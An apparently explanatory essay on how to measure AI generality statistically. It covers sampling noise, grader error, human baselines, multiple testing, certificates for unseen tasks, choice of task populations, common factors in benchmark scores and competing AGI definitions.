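A system can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. *evalci* (2026) notes that one language model's scores on the same test can differ between runs by more than the published gap between two models. Miller separates this noise from the luck of which tasks the tester drew. If the tester makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, the variance of the average score is

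$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attempts}}}{K}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much the system's success rate varies from task to task, and $\sigma^2_{\text{attempts}}$ measures how much its results vary when it repeats a task. More attempts shrink only the second part. More tasks shrink both.

In Miller's example, the system's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts, trying 1,000 tasks once each gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while trying 100 tasks ten times each gives 3.2 points. Writing a new task takes more work than repeating an old one, so repeating tasks is still worthwhile once a tester has run out of new ones. But even unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance in this example.

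Repeating each task is also the only way to distinguish a system that always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the rest from one that has a 95% chance of success on every task. With one attempt per task, the two would look identical. A workshop that can check the work and try again would probably prefer the second system, but the two are equally risky for a job nobody can repeat.

Graders make mistakes too. If an inspector wrongly rejects 1% of good engines, a perfect system has a 45% chance of failing the 59-task test, the same chance as a system that fails 1% of tasks and has a perfect inspector. If the inspector instead misses one bad engine in five, a system that fails 5% of tasks appears to fail only 4%, and the tester needs 74 passes instead of 59.

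Asking the same AI grader again helps little, and a different grader would be more useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each answer in one test set ten times, and the ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. For the model with the most consistent ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised their combined value from 1.116 to 1.123 independent ratings, because the model kept repeating its mistakes.

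### Noise in the human baseline

To claim that a system matches people, a tester also has to measure people, and small groups make that measurement imprecise. In De Silva and colleagues' test, nine practitioners averaged 45.0%. If such people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over nine of them has a margin of error of about 10 points, however many questions each person answers. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 35 people.

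Comparing people and machines on each task takes even more people. ARC Prize had about ten people try each of its games. If five out of ten finish a game, the true share of people who would finish it could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so a tester can't say with any confidence whether a system that succeeds 60% of the time is better or worse than people at that game.

People's scores also depend on which tasks they get. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls this the most important empirical result in research on testing practical performance. Someone good at gearboxes may be poor at wiring, so their score on a short test depends mostly on which of the two comes up. Giving people and the system the same tasks reduces the problem, because a hard task then lowers both scores, and its effect on the difference between them partly cancels out.

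Miller calculates that such a paired comparison of two language models needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that repeating a question would not change its score. If each model instead makes one pass-or-fail attempt at each question, with the same noise as in the earlier example, the test needs about 3,900. A human baseline adds the variation between people, so showing that a system is 3 points better than people is much harder than showing that it usually succeeds.

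### Testing many systems

The 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system applies to each one tested. If 20 systems that each succeed on exactly 95% of tasks take separate 59-task tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. A perfect record is therefore weak evidence if a company built 20 versions and announced only the one that passed.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of systems. With 20 systems, each can have only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which takes 117 tasks instead of 59. Doubling the number of tasks is therefore enough to test 20 times as many systems, but only if the company builds all 20 before seeing any results. If it adjusts each version based on the last one's score, the test becomes unreliable much faster.

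The correction can be stricter than necessary when the systems are closely related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many of the thousands of entries on one public leaderboard are variants of a few base models. Such variants tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so testing 20 of them gives fewer than 20 independent chances of a high score by luck.

The calculation is different for a claim that a system is good in every field. To show that a system fails on less than 5% of tasks in each of ten fields, a tester needs 59 independent tasks per field, or 590 in all, with no failures. No correction for testing several fields is necessary, because the claim is false if even one field is weak. But a system that succeeds on 99% of tasks in every field would pass all 590 only about once in 370 tries, so a sensible test would need to be longer and allow some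 failures in each field.

### A certificate for unseen tasks

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, combine the uncertainty about tasks with the uncertainty about attempts. They ask how likely a trained agent is to reach a chosen success rate on the next task it meets. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ tasks at random and let the agent attempt each one $m$ times.
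2. For each task, calculate a success rate that the agent's true rate almost certainly exceeds.
3. Count the tasks for which this cautious figure falls below the chosen rate, and use the count to calculate a minimum share of all tasks on which the agent reaches that rate.

The last step allows for a few of the cautious figures being wrong. The guarantee requires independent tasks drawn from the same distribution as future tasks, independent attempts at each task, and an agent that doesn't change during the test. It doesn't require any knowledge of the distribution or of how the agent was trained.

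The team tested the method with between 50 and 200 tasks and between 100 and 1,000 attempts at each. Putting a perfect record into their formulas for pass-or-fail tasks, with the 99% confidence they used, gives these guarantees:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Minimum share of tasks covered | Minimum success rate on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 300 | 88% | 97% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 93% | 99% |

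The share of tasks the certificate covers depends mostly on how many tasks the agent tried, and the success rate it guarantees depends mostly on how often the agent tried each one. The guarantee is cautious, covering 80% of tasks. If a tester knew that the agent met the chosen rate on all 50 sampled tasks, the zero-failure rule would cover 91% at the same confidence.

Schnitzer and colleagues checked their guarantees against ten million simulated attempts in each environment, and the guarantees held in every case. But the tasks were narrow. In two of the environments, they differed only in the mass and size of a simulated body that had to run or walk. Even the smallest of the three settings also takes 5,000 attempts. A simulator can easily run that many, but a robot that took ten hours to rebuild an engine would need nearly six years of continuous work.

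A tester who needs only to predict the outcome of the next attempt can try each task once, as in the zero-failure rule. Repeated attempts are necessary for claims about how reliably the system will do the same new job day after day.

In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) use "certificate" in a different sense. They train a network on successful examples to judge whether an agent is making progress at each step, and then count the steps that fail this check. Agents with fewer failed steps solved more of the unseen tasks. The method gets more information from each attempt and shows where an agent went wrong, but it gives no confidence level for the next task.

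### Can more items replace more tasks?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They define a system's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution of tasks and $f_M(t)$ is the performance of system $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1. A tester can estimate the average from a random sample of tasks, but it doesn't show how performance varies between tasks. A system that scores 1 on half of all tasks and 0 on the rest has the same generality as one that scores 0.5 on every task. Dhar and colleagues recognise this, and also propose measuring how success falls as tasks get harder.

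They then present a theorem that a test with $n$ tasks and $m$ items in each measures generality with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$. If that were right, adding items could make up for having fewer tasks. Ten tasks with 1,000 items each would be as good as 10,000 tasks with one item each, and a million items from a single task would measure generality very precisely.

The conclusion doesn't follow from their own derivation. They first obtain a bound that, apart from some slowly changing factors, has the form

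$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first term covers uncertainty about performance on the sampled tasks, and the second covers chance variation in which tasks the tester sampled. Adding items shrinks only the first term, so with unlimited items the total is still $b/\sqrt{n}$, whereas $1/\sqrt{nm}$ would fall to zero. The proof moves from one expression to the other without justifying the step.

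Suppose a system always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%. A test of ten tasks with 1,000 items each would have a standard error of 12.6 points. Using a million items per task would not reduce it, because every item in a task gives the same result. A test of 10,000 tasks with one item each would have a standard error of 0.4 points.

The $1/\sqrt{nm}$ rate is correct for measuring how well the system does on the particular tasks in the test. It would also be correct for generality if the system were equally good at every task, but whether it is equally good is a large part of what a test of generality should find out. The mathematics is the same as for tasks within a benchmark, one level down, so a tester with money for either new items or new tasks should nearly always buy new tasks.

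### From the claim to the number of tasks

The table below uses 95% confidence and counts each task once. It covers only tasks like those in the sample, because adding fields to a battery doesn't by itself show that the result extends beyond those fields, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues.

| Claim | Tasks needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 10% of tasks | 29 | No failures |
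| Fails on fewer than 5% | 59 | No failures |
| Fails on fewer than 5% | 93 | At most one failure |
| Fails on fewer than 5% | 181 | At most four failures |
| Fails on fewer than 5%, with 20 systems tested | 117 | No failures by the systems certified |
| Fails on fewer than 5% in each of ten fields | 590 | No failures in any field |
| Fails on fewer than 5%, with tasks in benchmarks of 100 and a correlation of 0.3 | About 1,900, in 19 benchmarks | No failures; rough estimate |
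| Fails on fewer than 1% | 299 | No failures |
| Fails on fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | No failures |
| Average score is within 5 points of the measured one | 738 | Any result |
| Average score is within 1 point of the measured one | 18,445 | Any result |
| One system is better than another, if the true gap is 3 points | 969 to about 3,900 | 80% chance of detecting the gap; depends on noise |

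## Which tasks should the sample be drawn from?

Pollsters can draw a random sample of voters from an electoral register, but no comparable list of tasks exists. Nobody knows how many kinds of task there are or how much each should count. The tester therefore has to choose a population of tasks, and a perfect record on 59 tasks drawn at random from it is evidence only about that population.

Suppose a definition of AGI requires success at 95% of all tasks, and a system succeeds at 99% of the tasks people do at a computer and 60% of those they do with their hands. If manual tasks have weight $w$, the system's overall success rate is $0.99(1-w) + 0.60w$.

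| Weight on manual tasks | Overall success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.1% | Pass |
| 10% | 95.1% | Pass |
| 11% | 94.7% | Fail |
| 50% | 79.5% | Fail |

The system is the same in every row. A larger sample would measure each success rate more precisely but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows.

### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the weight on each task, a measure of performance and a limit on resources such as computing time. A system must also meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer and robustness. The breadth condition requires it to reach a set standard on all but a small permitted share of the tasks.

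According to one theorem, a system can qualify under one weighting of the tasks and fail under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, then moves it all to one it does badly. Another theorem shows that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible weighted average score is its score on its worst task. A system can therefore meet a standard under every weighting only if it meets that standard on every task, which no person could do for a long and varied list.

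Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weights can make a system stop qualifying, but small changes are enough only for systems already close to the limit on failures. The theorem is weaker than Majumdar's claim because its proof requires moving more than the tolerated share of weight onto a task the system fails. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on none, more than 5% of the weight has to move. If the system already fails on 4%, moving about 1% is enough.

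According to a further theorem, no finite test can correctly decide whether a system qualifies under all possible weightings. The printed proof treats two weightings as almost impossible to tell apart, but they can be easy to distinguish. For example, a system that never fails under one weighting always passes a 59-task test, while a system that fails on 10% of tasks under another passes about once in 500 tries. Still, no finite test can reliably separate a failure rate just below the limit from one just above it.

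The paper's last main result is that no program can always determine from a system's code whether the system is an AGI. The result relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs with no limit on their running time. But Majumdar's definition limits resources, so someone could in principle check a finite list of tasks by running the system on each one. A tester who samples tasks and accepts a small risk of error doesn't need a program that can always determine this from the code.

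These problems with the proofs don't affect the paper's most useful conclusion, which is that a claim of AGI is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and their weights. The claim can cover a range of weights. In the example above, a tester could say the system meets the 95% standard as long as manual tasks make up no more than 10% of the total.

### Why not count every possible task equally?

Weighting every possible task equally makes generality impossible. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, a family of results from the 1990s, show that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen when their performance is averaged this way.

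Suppose a system has to learn to predict whether an engine will start, given whether it has fuel, a spark and compression. These facts can combine in eight ways, and the system has seen what happens in seven of them. Two rules fit those seven cases, one in which the engine starts in the eighth case and one in which it doesn't. If both rules are equally likely, even a brilliant system can predict the eighth case no better than a coin toss.

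In the real world, one of the two rules is more likely than the other. An engine needs fuel, a spark and compression, and a system that has learned this from other engines can apply it to this one. Most of the 256 possible rules for the eight cases make no mechanical sense. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million cases, and almost every possible rule is a list with so little pattern that a program to reproduce it would have to be about as long as the list itself.

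The theorems therefore rule out a system that is good at every logically possible task, but not one that is good at nearly every task that arises in our world. If general intelligence required the former, people wouldn't have it either, because they can't learn patternless rules. A tester has to favour some tasks over others and be able to justify the choice.

### All computable environments, weighted by simplicity

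Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very broad population in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It contains every environment that a computer program could generate, provided that the total reward is limited. Since there are infinitely many of these environments, they can't all have the same weight, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight:

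$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The measure formalizes the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter arrived at this idea after surveying some 70 informal definitions. However, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the measure can't be used directly on real agents.

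The weights also favour environments that have little to do with most real tasks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. A realistic simulation of a V6 engine would need a program far longer than that, so learning to rebuild the engine would barely change the score.

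Complexity also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. *Universal Intelligence* notes that switching languages changes the complexity by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of 20 bits, which is negligible in a program of a million bits, changes a task's weight by a factor of about a million.

A tester could exploit this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a suitable choice of language can make an agent's score depend almost wholly on any one environment. If a language used the single digit 0 to run a V6 simulator and required every other program to begin with ten 1s, the simulator would have a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together would have at most 1/1,024. Requiring the simplest possible reference machine would prevent this trick, but the score would still depend mostly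 on very simple environments.

### Paid work, ability tests and invented tasks

*Tasks people are paid for* come closer to what most people want from an AGI, and they are easier to list. The US government's O*NET database, for example, describes roughly 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations. A tester could weight the tasks by the hours people spend on them or by the wages paid for them. Weighting by wages would make an hour of surgery count for much more than an hour of cleaning.

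A sample drawn only from paid work would leave out raising one's own children, cooking at home and learning a new game for fun. The list of paid tasks also changes as technology improves. Companies once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic, and stopped when machines could do it more cheaply. If AI takes over a task and people are no longer paid for it, the task drops off the list, so a system's score could fall because tasks that AI does well are no longer counted. Developers also have the most reason to train for paid tasks, which makes it harder to find unseen examples.

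*Tasks from human ability tests* cover many mental skills, and psychologists have decades of human results on them. But test designers choose questions that reveal differences between people, so they have little reason to include tasks that almost everyone can do but that can be very hard for machines, such as finding the light switch in an unfamiliar room.

A task may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models text versions of 13 psychology tasks. They grouped the tasks by the ability each was designed to study, such as working memory or social reasoning, and tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on a given task. The groups reduced the prediction error by 3%, with a margin of error that included zero. About one in seven random groupings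 did at least as well.

One reason may be that the text versions changed the tasks. In the digit-span test, people repeat a list of numbers from memory, but the models could still see the list when they repeated it. The result also comes from models with at most 141 billion parameters, so stronger models might perform differently. It still shows why a tester can't assume that three tasks that represent memory in people also represent it in a language model.

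*Tasks that judges invent on the spot* are the hardest to train for. A judge could hand a system a broken toaster, or ask it to plan a wedding for two families who don't speak to each other. But the population is then whatever tasks the judges think of, and another panel might think of very different ones. Judges will also tend to choose tasks they can explain and mark quickly. If they try to find the system's weaknesses, its failure rate will reflect how good they are at finding them and won't estimate how often the system fails on tasks in general.

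A tester can reduce this problem by telling judges how to choose. For instance, the tester could contact randomly chosen adults at random times and ask what they are doing. The tasks would come from a definite population: everything adults do while awake, weighted by how long they spend on it. This method would include unpaid work and easy tasks, but it would rarely find important but uncommon ones, such as delivering a baby in a taxi.

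### Benchmarks said to cover everything

In practice, most benchmark designers haven't sampled from any of these populations. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare benchmarks presented as tests of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook in their paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but it has an oddly specific room for carrots, a vaguely defined "Tall Hall", and a last door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

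Raji and colleagues argue that designers built general tests from whatever data was easy to get, and call the results "samples of convenience". Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tests whose G stands for "general". ImageNet had 20 times as many categories as the leading collections before it, and one of its creators later described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Adding more pictures or tests doesn't fix the sampling problem, because convenient sources can leave out the same things however much a designer takes from them.

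A benchmark can measure performance on a broad population of tasks if its designer can define that population and sample from it. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that no benchmark made from a dataset can measure general ability, partly because any dataset is finite. But a finite sample can represent a much larger population, as when a pollster selects 1,000 people at random to represent a country. The paper compares general benchmarks to a storybook museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but nobody chose the museum's rooms from a list of everything. A claim based on a properly sampled benchmark should name the population it covers instead of "everything".

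### Scores that rise together

A tester might not need a perfect sample if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

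*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce correlations like these. It starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Suppose we give each model one number for general ability and each benchmark one number for how strongly it depends on that ability. If these numbers reproduce most of the differences in the table, a single *common factor* explains most of the variance. *Principal component analysis* is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. With ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.73 with one another, this sum explains about 76% of the variance. If they were uncorrelated, it would explain 10%.

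In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a stronger common factor in language models than the one psychologists usually find in people, which explains 40 to 50% of the variance. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that three components together explained about 97% of the variance, and interpreted them as general ability, reasoning and programming. Newer studies include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

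| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

The studies use different methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But the range is wide, and the lowest figure comes from the psychology tasks, which differ most from ordinary AI benchmarks. For benchmarks created since 2023, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variance to the first component. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three with another that found one.

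*Item-response theory* adds the difficulty of each question. A correct answer to a hard question then indicates more ability than a correct answer to an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar method to whole benchmarks. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how sharply the score rises with capability. If capability and difficulty are equal, the predicted score is 50%. If capability is 2 units higher and $\alpha$ is 1, the predicted score is 88%.

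Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variance in scores. The team says it represented capability as a single number for simplicity, and that one number can't fully capture what a model can do.

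### Why a common factor doesn't show generality

A common factor helps to rank models and sometimes to predict their scores. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, using a formula fitted only to weaker models. If a new benchmark fits the usual pattern, testing 10 to 20 well-chosen models on it may be enough to predict how others will do.

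The ranking is less reliable at the top. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues compared a public leaderboard of over 4,000 models with a ranking by an estimated common factor. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% ranked in the top 10% on the common factor, but only one model ranked in the top 1% on both.

Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can't show whether any of them does well. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on each of five benchmarks. A common factor explains all the variance, yet the best model fails 70% of the time. If every model scored zero at rebuilding engines, an engine benchmark would have no variance and would add nothing to the factor analysis, although it would reveal a weakness they all share.

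Scores can also rise together because companies build their models in similar ways. Krakauer notes that models aren't independent draws from a population, as people in a psychology study roughly are. Developers train them on overlapping text and design each one to improve on the last, so later models do better than early ones at most things. Removing the effect of release date reduced the variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%. In Hou and colleagues' study, removing the effect of model size reduced it from 39% to 27%. Much of the common factor remained in both cases.

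Near-copies of the same model aren't the whole explanation either. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those that were too similar, leaving 591. They got much the same results from two larger samples that they filtered less strictly. They still don't call their factor artificial general intelligence, because none of their 12 tests measured spatial ability.

Epoch AI describes two possible causes of a common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability helps with everything, so improving it also improves results on tasks nobody worked on. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only the deep one gives us reason to expect success on a kind of task that developers have ignored.

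There is some evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI found a weaker second component that separates models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it, which fits the company's focus on agentic coding. But the component was only borderline significant, and both explanations could be partly right.

One way to distinguish them would be to test models on unusual tasks that no developer had prepared for, and see whether the common factor predicts the results. The ARC-AGI-3 games came close to such a test when they were new. Inkling 2 Small did very badly on them despite its high scores on the earlier ARC puzzles, though its harness may partly explain this.

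To predict a score with the formula from item-response theory, a tester needs the benchmark's difficulty as well as the model's capability, and can learn that difficulty only by testing some models on the benchmark. A common factor can therefore reduce the number of tests each model has to take, but it can't replace testing on kinds of task that nobody has tried.

### A stratified sample

A tester can cover more kinds of task by dividing the population into groups, or *strata*, and drawing tasks at random from each. This is *stratified sampling*. If stratum $h$ has a weight of $w_h$ and the system succeeds at a share $s_h$ of the tasks sampled from it, the overall score is

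$$\sum_h w_h s_h$$

The weights are now explicit, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own without rerunning the test. Stratified sampling can also improve precision. In the earlier example, with manual and computer tasks weighted equally, a simple random sample of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.0 points. Taking 50 tasks from each group reduces it to 3.5. Taking 83 manual and 17 computer tasks reduces it to 2.9, because the system's results vary more on manual tasks.

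The table shows one possible set of strata, based on differences that have affected results in earlier tests.

| Dimension | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Repair, health care, law, teaching and six others | 10 |
| Way of acting | Writing text, operating software, handling objects | 3 |
| Time a skilled person needs | Minutes, hours, days | 3 |
| How the environment works | As usual, or with familiar actions having new results | 2 |
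| Instructions | Rules and goal stated, or left for the system to discover | 2 |

These levels make $10 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 360$ combinations, or cells. A few cells may be nearly empty, but most contain real tasks. For example, repairing an unfamiliar two-stroke engine without a manual involves handling objects for several hours. Some familiar actions have new results, and the system has to discover the rules itself.

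With one task in each cell, the test would take about three person-years to prepare, if a specialist needs two days per task. It would include 36 tasks in each field and 120 of each length. If the system passed all 36 in a field, the tester could be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 8% of such tasks, provided the tasks are independent and the 36 cells count equally.

One task can't show how reliable the system is within a cell. Showing that it fails on fewer than 5% of tasks in every cell would require 59 passes in each, or 21,240 tasks in all, which would take about 190 person-years to prepare. A sensible compromise is to start with one task per cell, then use new tasks to examine any cells where the system looks weak or mistakes would be dangerous.

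The tester still needs a source of tasks for each cell, and combining the candidate populations is more useful than choosing one. Occupational databases can supply paid work, and surveys of how people spend their time can supply unpaid work. Judges can invent tasks for cells that these sources don't cover well, especially those where the environment works in a new way.

Stratifying by known dimensions doesn't guarantee coverage of unknown ones. For example, a tester who knew nothing about the taxi models might leave out detours, and would then miss the main weakness of the model trained on shortest routes. This is a good reason to draw tasks at random within each cell, since real jobs bring interruptions, missing tools and unclear requests that a designer might overlook.

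## Can AGI be defined as matching people on a large battery of unseen tasks?

A definition of AGI as matching people on a battery of unseen tasks has to specify whether the system must match a typical person overall or on every task. The second standard is much stricter. Half of adults score above the median on an overall test of ability, but if a test measured ten unrelated abilities, only about one adult in a thousand would score above the median on all ten. The definition also has to specify which people the system is compared with and who chooses the tasks. Researchers have made very different choices, so a system can be an AGI under one definition and fall far short of another.

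### Which tasks, and how many?

The 18 possible definitions of AGI in a list that circulated online in 2022 vary widely. One of the least demanding requires a system to match people, or the best existing AI, on two well-known benchmarks that weren't in its training data. One of the most demanding requires it to do everything that any person can do with a computer. Others require a single feat, such as driving a truck across America or beating a human lawyer in court.

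The list also includes a four-part test from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The system has to pass as human for two hours with judges trying to unmask it, assemble a large model of a Ferrari from instructions, solve 90% of a set of programming problems with its first answer, and average 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject. These parts differ from one another much more than fifty engines would. But four parts are a tiny sample of what people can do, and developers can train on the public questions used in the last two.

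Some proposals start from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of human test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. The paper divides these into 47 narrower abilities, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or keeping a musical beat. Physical skills, such as rebuilding an engine, don't count toward a system's score.

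Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also use ten abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, but their list is different: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They count movement as part of generation and leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware. Neither team says how many tasks to use. With 59 independent tasks for each ability and no failures allowed, either battery would need 590 tasks.

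An earlier Google DeepMind proposal, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI matches or beats the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, so anyone applying their levels must still choose a battery of tasks.

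Other tests consist of a few large tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus is a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their tasks are:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- understand a new novel
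- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre discoveries
- convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

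In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes that a judge design a task that takes several days on a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional. One judge setting one job gives a sample of one, as the engine did, so a convincing version would need many judges.

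| Proposal | Tasks | Number | Unseen? | Compared with | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | Conversation, model car, exam, programming | 4 parts | Partly | People in the conversation, fixed marks elsewhere | Pass all four |
| *Levels of AGI* | Most cognitive tasks | Left open | Left open | Adults with the relevant skill | Median or better for "competent" |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental abilities | 47 narrower abilities | Testers can use new questions | Well-educated adult | Total score of 100% |
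| Burnell and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Left open | Yes, ideally in private sets | Adults who finished secondary school | A percentile for each ability |
| Marcus and Brundage | Books, films, games, law, code, science | 10 | New items, known tasks | Ordinary adults up to the very best | 8 of 10 |
| *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* | Computer work | 1 per judge | Yes | Skilled professional | As good as the professional |

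### New items or new tasks?

None of these six proposals requires zero-shot success in the strict sense. In the bet, for example, the film must be new to the system, but developers have known since 2024 that a film would be part of the test. Marcus and Brundage also allow some tailoring, as long as the ten tasks don't need ten completely separate systems. They suggest a limit of $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They argue that nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. Ng's judge keeps the job secret but then provides training, so the test measures learning on the job as well as what the system can already do.

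Burnell and colleagues come closest to proposing a battery of unseen tasks. Their protocol is to test the system on tasks for every ability, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and then plot where the system falls in the human range for each ability. They say the tasks should be private and should vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The system may see worked examples, as long as people see them too.

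Nobody could run this protocol when it came out, because several of the abilities lacked good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These are five of the ten abilities, so any claim in March 2026 that a system matched people on this battery would have been premature.

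### Which people?

The choice of human baseline can greatly change a system's apparent level. Suppose 1% of adults are mechanics, nobody else can rebuild an engine, and a system rebuilds engines better than 60% of mechanics. The system is at the 60th percentile of skilled adults, which is "competent" on the scale in *Levels of AGI*, but at the 99.6th percentile of all adults. For things that nearly everyone practises, such as recognising faces, the two baselines would give similar results.

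Burnell and colleagues propose using a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school as the human baseline. They want to include a wide range of people, but also to learn how systems will perform in situations that require some education. This baseline is reasonable for general abilities, but not for specialised work. For example, a company choosing a system to rebuild engines needs to know how it compares with mechanics.

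*A Definition of AGI* describes a "well-educated adult" rather than testing a sample of them, and some of its requirements don't fit that description. For example, it requires the ability to produce images and short videos, which few well-educated adults could do without software. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people.

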